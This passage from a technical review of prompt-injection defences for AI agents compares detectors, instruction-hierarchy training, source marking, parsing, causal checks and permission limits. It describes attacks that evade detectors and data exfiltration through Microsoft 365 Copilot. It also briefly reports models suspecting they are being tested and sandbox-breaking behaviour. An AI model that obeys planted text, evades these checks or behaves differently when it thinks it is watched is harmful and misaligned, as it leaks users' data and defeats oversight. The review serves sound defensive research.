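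These rates come from a search that received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger writing a web page would rarely see. The search could also use as much computing power as it needed, so the rates don't measure how likely a single page is to succeed. But many detectors are free to download, so an attacker can practise on a private copy for as long as they like.

Later tests had mixed results. Biswas used a language model to rewrite injections without access to the detectors' internals, and the detectors' miss rate rose close to 100%. Some of the rewritten attacks still worked on a model. *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports that an attack aimed at one detector cut its detection rate from 100% to zero, while a combination of detectors caught all 20 of the same texts. This is encouraging but weak evidence for combining detectors, because nobody had adapted the texts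 to evade the full combination, and catching 20 out of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 83%.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026), a layered system for detecting jailbreaks, remained effective in two adaptive tests run by its own developers. One test added standard injection phrases, and the other swapped words for synonyms to defeat one component. Overall detection improved in the second test, perhaps because changes that evaded one component made the text easier for another to flag. Both tests involved far less effort than the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

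*WARD* (2026) takes a more promising approach by training a guard for web agents against an adaptive attacker. In each round, the attacker looks for texts that get past the current guard, and the guard then trains on them. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Such training also can't remove the overlap between true and false statements.

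### Filters in deployed products

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files, leak confidential data after receiving a single email. The email's wording got it past the classifier that Microsoft used to detect injections. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the researchers published it in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

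Attackers have also started adding text meant to fool the filters themselves. Sublime Security, an email security company, found phishing emails with long passages of harmless filler hidden in tiny type, including a newsletter and an entire romance novel. Its researchers believe the senders hoped an AI-based spam filter would judge the whole message by the filler. "We did not see it work," Luke Wescott of Sublime told IT Brew, although he had seen a few dozen cases in one week. These emails targeted spam filters, not agents, so they show only that some attackers think AI filters are worth trying to fool.

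### What filters are good for

Filters still stop simple attacks. A filter that matches a known template can block every copy of it, and a few dozen templates covered most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. Their search favoured familiar phrases, but the result still suggests that many people who plant injections make little effort to disguise them. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, because detectors are easy to add and don't require changes to the agent's model.

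A separate check can also catch attacks that the agent would follow. *BrowseSafe++* tested fifteen models both as agents and as detectors. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection as an agent, it had flagged the same injection when used only as a detector. Running the agent's model a second time as a detector could therefore prevent some failures, but it would also raise false alarms.

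Filters can also help security staff detect attack campaigns. One flag means little when most flags are false, but a burst of flags from one website, or the same suspicious text in many customers' inboxes, is much stronger evidence. Staff can use such patterns to investigate a campaign and add its wording to the filter. For this purpose, the filter can log flags without blocking anything, so false alarms don't interrupt the user's task.

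## Defences beyond filtering

A filter can stop only the hostile text it detects. Other defences try to make undetected hostile text less effective or less damaging by changing the model, the text it reads or the actions it can take.

### Training the model to rank its sources

Instruction-hierarchy training gives a model conversations in which a trusted message conflicts with a less trusted one, and rewards it for following the trusted one. Guo and colleagues built IH-Challenge, OpenAI's public set of such tasks. They define correct behaviour as a process of elimination, which starts with every possible response and takes the messages in order of rank, from the system down to tools:

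B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if that leaves any response; otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

B_i is the set of responses still acceptable after message *i*, and C_i is the set of responses that would satisfy message *i*. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and a web page contains a request for it, no response satisfies both the system message and the request, so the request has no effect.

The tasks, such as avoiding a certain word, are deliberately easy, so a failure usually means that the model followed the wrong source. A short program grades each response, because a model in training can learn to fool a language-model judge. A second model writes the conflicting messages, tests them on the current version of the model in training, and revises them. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, and the model fails these if it refuses. When these tasks were left out of training,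 the average score on tests for needless refusals fell from 95% to 83%.

After this training, GPT-5-Mini resisted 100% of a fixed internal set of injections, up from 44%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, its score rose only from 88% to 91%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts. The attackers broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, despite averaging 52 attempts per task on the trained model and 33 on the original. Adding a second copy of the model to check each response lowered the trained model's rate to 7.1%. The human attackers worked on IH-Challenge tasks, so their results don't measure harmful tool calls.

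The training made the model slightly worse in ordinary use. Its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%. The model also remained vulnerable to attack. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against it, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily.

The attacks that the trained model resisted better included fake system messages, so the training helps against false claims of authority. It helps less against requests that fit the user's task. Under the rule above, a model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with everything ranked above it, and a planted request to copy a summary to the compliance team is compatible with writing the summary. In principle, OpenAI's Model Spec rules out such requests by giving tool output no authority, but training on conflicts doesn't directly teach a model to ignore a request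 that conflicts with nothing. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also relies on conflicts. It generates its training examples from pairs of instructions for processing text, and runs both as code to get a right and a wrong response. Ranking instructions also doesn't cover the false notice that the 9:15 has sold out, because the notice contains no instruction.

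### Rates in recent system cards

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results that Anthropic published in July 2026 from a test built by the security firm Gray Swan. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
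| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. An outside firm designed the test, but Anthropic chose which results to publish, including those for its competitors' models.

Agents that control a browser used to do much worse. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 31.5% of attempts to hijack Opus 4.8 succeeded without Anthropic's additional safeguards, and 0.5% succeeded with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is still consistent with a true success rate of about 2%.

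Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, shows the model matching or outperforming Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says that both models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A low attack success rate on a benchmark could therefore be partly due to the model recognising the benchmark.

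The rates also depend on the attacker. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, the links between ChatGPT and outside services. An earlier Anthropic figure of 1% came from an adaptive attacker that combined several known techniques, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

Attack success also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 30. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack while others resisted every attempt,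 so an average rate can obscure a few scenarios where attacks work reliably.

None of these published rates separates the attacks by style, and a model can resist one collection of attacks well yet still be vulnerable to another style. Opus 5 has the lowest rate in the table, but when Edelman and colleagues tested it, it was one of the models that carried out requests in forged user messages as often as those in real ones. That test measured impersonation, not harm. The rates also describe whole models, so they don't show how much instruction-hierarchy training contributed.

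### Marking where text comes from

Software can label text more clearly so that a model is less likely to mistake who wrote it. Spotlighting does this within the prompt. The simplest version puts delimiters around tool output and tells the model to ignore any commands between them. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting as one layer of its defences.

Delimiters alone give little protection. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of user tasks the agent completed when not under attack. The second is the success rate of the strongest attack they tried, an injected command headed as an important message.

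| Defence | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 26.5% | 49% / 22.2% | 84% / 29.8% |
| Delimiters | 70% / 23.3% | 51% / 13.2% | 80% / 25.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 69% / 14.8% | 55% / 11.8% | 77% / 16.9% |
| Offering only the tools the task needs | 65% / 5.7% | 44% / 5.6% | 72% / 7.9% |
| Parsing and checking tool output | 48% / 0.5% | 29% / 0.0% | 45% / 0.1% |

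The completion rates come from 97 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. Repeating the user's request after the tool output worked better than delimiters, but neither is enough protection for an agent that can send money. In the ChatInject experiments, such additions to the prompt also did not eliminate the advantage of forged chat markup. These additions may become less useful as models improve. Guo and colleagues found that extra checks and reminders helped the original GPT-5-Mini, but they helped the trained version less and reduced its ability more, and some made it less robust.

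Role embeddings build the label into the model. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal to learn a vector for each role and add it to the vector of every token from that role. The word "book" would then enter the model as

*e*(book) + *r*(user) or *e*(book) + *r*(tool)

depending on whether it came from the traveller or from the operator's page. A stranger can't forge the second vector by typing, because the software adds it. It also marks every word, whereas a role tag marks only the start of a message. The drawback is that someone has to change and retrain the model, which a company renting a closed model can't do. Nor does the vector force later layers to respect it. Style outweighed ordinary role tags in the probes by Ye and colleagues, and it might outweigh this signal too.

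Developers who can't alter the model can use its existing message roles to separate untrusted text from the user's instructions. An application that pastes a customer's email into the user's message gives the email the same authority as the user. It could instead write a mock tool call, as if the model had asked to read the email, and put the text in the result. Zenity Labs saw a similar benefit on a very small model, where attacks succeeded far less often once tool results had their own message instead of sharing the model's turn. The protection depends on how reliably the model gives tool messages less authority than user messages.

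Even a perfect label of the text's source would not stop the sold-out notice from steering the agent. The notice is already identifiable as web page text, and the user sent the agent to that page for information.

### Changing the text before the agent reads it

Software can also remove the parts of a tool's output that the agent doesn't need. In Yu, Cheng and Liu's method, the model first states what data it expects from a tool call, what format the data should have and which values would make sense. A separate step then extracts only that data. For the train page, this might be a departure time, a price in euros, a journey time and whether seats are available. A casual line in the customer's voice, a forged thought or a paragraph of praise would not fit any of these fields.

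Some tasks, such as summarising an email, need free text. For these, Yu, Cheng and Liu show the tool output to a model and check whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, they have the model delete whatever triggered the call.

The two steps together stopped nearly every attack, but they cut the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-32B completed from 84% to 45%. With parsing alone, it completed 64% and 0.8% of attacks got through, though that average also counts runs without an attack. The model that does the parsing also has to read the hostile text, so an attacker who knew about it might do better than the three fixed templates Yu, Cheng and Liu used, which weren't written to fool it.

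They also name the main gap. Parsing removes the attacker's style but can leave false information in place. If a user asks to pay a doctor and a planted note gives a false email address for him, the address has the right format and the agent calls no unexpected tool. Similarly, "seats available: no" is a valid entry for the 9:15 even if the train has seats.

Neutral rewriting would keep a text's content but remove its style. The idea is appealing because plain rewording cut the success rate of forged reasoning from 61% to 10% in an experiment by Ye and colleagues. But they ran that experiment to find out why the attack worked. They knew which passage to rewrite, the attacker didn't adapt, and the agent didn't have to finish a task using the rewritten text. A deployed system would have to rewrite every page, and the rewriting model could misstate a price or follow an injected instruction.

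Forged reasoning is also unusually well suited to rewriting, because it has a distinctive style to remove. User commands have no single style, since people write to agents in fragments, formal letters and everything in between. Forged reasoning scored 63% for Userness even after it was rewritten into ordinary prose. A rewrite that preserves meaning must also keep any claim that a message came from the user, and such claims alone raised Userness in the template experiment.

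### Checking what caused an action

A planted command does no harm if the model ignores it, so some defences look for signs that the model is acting on it. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, propose IntentGuard, which makes the model begin its reasoning with a list of the instructions it intends to follow and update the list at the end if those intentions have changed. Software then searches the input for the origin of each instruction. If one came from tool output, the system asks the user to confirm it, or masks the passage and runs the model again.

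Kang and colleagues tested this with an attacking model that revised its injections after seeing the target's reasoning. On AgentDojo, these attacks succeeded 72% of the time against an unprotected Qwen3-32B and 9% of the time with IntentGuard. Results for gpt-oss-20b were similar. IntentGuard raised no false alarms in the runs without attacks. The completion rate for ordinary tasks fell in only one of the four combinations of model and benchmark, from 84% to 81%.

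The method depends on the list being complete. In one analysis, the model followed 30.2% of all instructions, including 10.9% that it hadn't listed, so more than a third of the instructions it followed were missing from the list. These figures include the user's own instructions, so they don't show the share of injections missed, but an attacker could try to write injections that the model follows without listing. The software also has to steer the model's reasoning, which is simple with the open models in the study and may be impossible with a closed one.

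The system that Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, developed doesn't ask the model for its reasons. It acts when the agent proposes a sensitive tool call, such as sending or writing something, and measures how much each part of the input contributed to that call. For an input *C*, a part *X* and a proposed call *Y*, the contribution is

Δ_X = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

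P is the probability that the model writes the call. A large Δ_X means that the call becomes much less likely when *X* is removed. By default, CausalArmor intervenes if any tool output contributed more to the call than the user's request did.

Suppose a command on the train page leads the agent to email the user's passport details to the operator. The call has a probability of 60%, which would fall to 50% without the user's request and to 0.1% without the page (these probabilities are invented). The request contributes log(0.60/0.50) ≈ 0.2 and the page log(0.60/0.001) ≈ 6.4, so CausalArmor flags the page. It has another model remove the instruction, then deletes the reasoning the agent produced after reading the page, because that reasoning may already justify the attacker's request. Leaving the reasoning in place raised the average attack success rate from 0.29% to 1.75%.

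Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on a standard injection and on attacks that imitated system notices and error messages. In a harder test, a model playing the attacker read the conversation and rewrote entries in a shop's product database. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 89% of the time without a defence and 3.7% of the time with CausalArmor. With CausalArmor, the agent took 38% longer and completed 71% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. This attacker tailored its text to the conversation but didn't search for weaknesses in CausalArmor. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread an instruction over several tool outputs so that none of them stands out.

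They also derive an upper limit on the chance of a successful attack over a task:

*T* × *M* × e^−(β + γ)

*T* is the number of steps and *M* the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action when the suspect text is absent, and γ measures how strongly the cleaned text favours that action. With 10 steps, 20 harmful actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.9%. But the derivation assumes that γ is positive, and therefore that the system found and cleaned the hostile text. Developers can use the limit to estimate how much a good clean-up helps, but it gives no guarantee against text that gets past the check.

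This defence would miss the false notice about the 9:15. Suppose the agent proposes to book the 9:40 with 80% probability. Without the page, the probability might be 5%, but without the user's request it would be close to zero, because the agent would have no reason to book anything, so the request still contributes more than the page. A stricter threshold could flag the page, but it would also flag honest pages, since a useful timetable should influence which train the agent books.

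### Limiting the damage

Some defences assume that an agent will sometimes believe or obey the wrong text. OpenAI compares such an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and has to deal with dishonest customers. The employer trains the worker but also caps the refunds.

OpenAI decides where limits are needed by looking for combinations of a source and a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a web page or an email. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or following a link. An attacker needs both. The danger of following a link is easy to overlook. A web address can carry data, so an agent that opens an address containing the user's name sends that name to whoever runs the site.

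OpenAI built Safe Url for this case, designing it to detect when information from a conversation would be sent to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and prompts the agent to try another way. OpenAI says its link safeguards are meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL itself, and don't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of misleading instructions. OpenAI's account of Safe Url doesn't include rates for missed leaks or needless interruptions.

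Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The train agent needs a timetable search, a page reader and a booking tool, but not access to the user's email. In the comparison by Yu, Cheng and Liu, a model chose the necessary tools before the agent started work. This cut the attack success rate to between 6% and 8%. Success on ordinary tasks fell by about 11 percentage points for Qwen3-32B but did not fall for gpt-oss-120b. An attack can still succeed if the permitted tools can do what the attacker wants.

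CaMeL, a 2025 design, goes further by separating control flow (the agent's steps) from data (the values it handles). A model that sees only the user's request writes the steps as a program: fetch the timetables, extract the details, pick a train, book it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the pages and fills in the values. The software records each value's source and checks the value against a policy before a tool can use it. Text on the operator's page can therefore change a price in the program's data but can't add a step that emails a passport. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's FIDES also controls how information flows through an agent, using fixed rules instead of a model's judgement.

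This gives firmer protection than training because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but it makes the agent less flexible. An agent can't easily plan every step in advance if it has to react to what it finds, and Kim and colleagues left CaMeL out of their shop test because they considered it inapplicable to a conversation. Kang and colleagues add that such rules offer little protection against an attacker who wants to plant misinformation or a phishing link in a summary, since neither changes the agent's steps or where the data goes.

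Permission limits also miss attacks that steer the agent from one allowed call to another. A policy defines a set of allowed calls, and the check tests only whether the proposed call is in that set. Sending a passport to a stranger is outside the set, so the check can block it even if the page has completely convinced the agent. Bookings for the 9:15 and the 9:40 are both in the set, because the user authorised the agent to book either. The check therefore allows the 9:40 even if the agent chose it because of a lie or a flattering description.

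A tighter limit doesn't solve this, because a €50 price cap would block the 9:40 at €62 even when the 9:15 really had sold out and the user would have paid the difference. Asking the user to confirm helps only if the question includes the right information. A user is likely to approve "Book the 9:40 for €62?", but has a reason to check if told that the rival's page is the only source for the claim that the 9:15 is full. Correcting a false fact requires a second source, which also protected agents from the false dashboards in ClawSafety and the fake cryptocurrency site.

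### Protecting the choice between tools

A biased choice needs a different remedy, because there may be no false fact to check. One option is a curated registry, where someone reviews each tool before agents can use it. Reviewers can reject malicious tools and require evidence for claims such as 100,000 users. The registry should also store the approved description and flag any change, because a developer could otherwise add promotional wording after the review. A registry takes work to run, keeps out some useful new tools and gives whoever runs it power over the market.

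The registry or the agent's own software could also replace sellers' descriptions with neutral ones in a standard format. The ToolTweak experiments support this only in part, because optimised descriptions kept much of their advantage after a neutral paraphrase. A stricter version would also replace the tool's name and limit the description to its function, inputs, price and limits. Shuffling the order of the tools would offset, at least on average, the models' strong preference for whichever comes first.

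Wording matters less still if the software chooses by measured performance. It could record how often each tool returned a correct result, how long it took and what it cost, and use the model only to judge from the descriptions which tools suit the job. But the software needs about 430 calls to each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that works 95% of the time and one that works 90% of the time. A new tool has no record, so the software must send it some requests to build one. A dishonest developer could also behave well until the tool has a good record. And somebody has to define a correct result, which is easier for a timetable than for a web search.

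Pre-selecting the tools for a task, as in the least-privilege experiment, doesn't solve the problem, because the model that selects them may read the same persuasive descriptions. Product descriptions can sway a model in a similar way. In the train example, ordinary code could rank the options by price and journey time once a parser has extracted these figures, so the praise for the 9:40 would have no effect. But the ranking would be less useful to a traveller who cares about comfort, because most of the evidence about comfort is in the prose.

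The table compares the defences. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, since no study has tested all of these defences against the same attacks. Hidden text has no separate column because most defences treat it the same as visible text once a model has received it.

| Defence | Commands with borrowed authority | Requests that fit the task | False statements | Persuasive descriptions | Main cost |
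|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-hierarchy training | Good, though forged markup still works on some models | Weak if nothing conflicts | None | None | Slightly worse answers |
| Source marking | Partial | Weak | None | None | Low for delimiters; retraining for role embeddings |
| Parsing into fixed fields | Strong | Strong | None if the format is valid | Strong | Many failed tasks |
| Neutral rewriting | Promising for forged reasoning, untested as a defence | Weak | None | Partial | Lost detail and an extra model |
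| Intent and causal checks | Strong in tests | Partial | None | None | Delay and extra computing |
| CaMeL and permission limits | Block forbidden actions | Block forbidden actions | None among permitted actions | None among permitted actions | Less flexible agents |
| Safe Url | Blocks leaks through links | Blocks leaks through links | None | None | Interruptions |
| Checking a second source | None | Weak | Strong if the source is independent | Partial | More searching |
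| Choosing by measured performance | None | None | Partial, for claims about the tool | Strong once data exist | Many trial calls |
| Comparing visible and extracted text | Only if hidden | Only if hidden | Only if hidden | Only if hidden | False alarms on honest pages |
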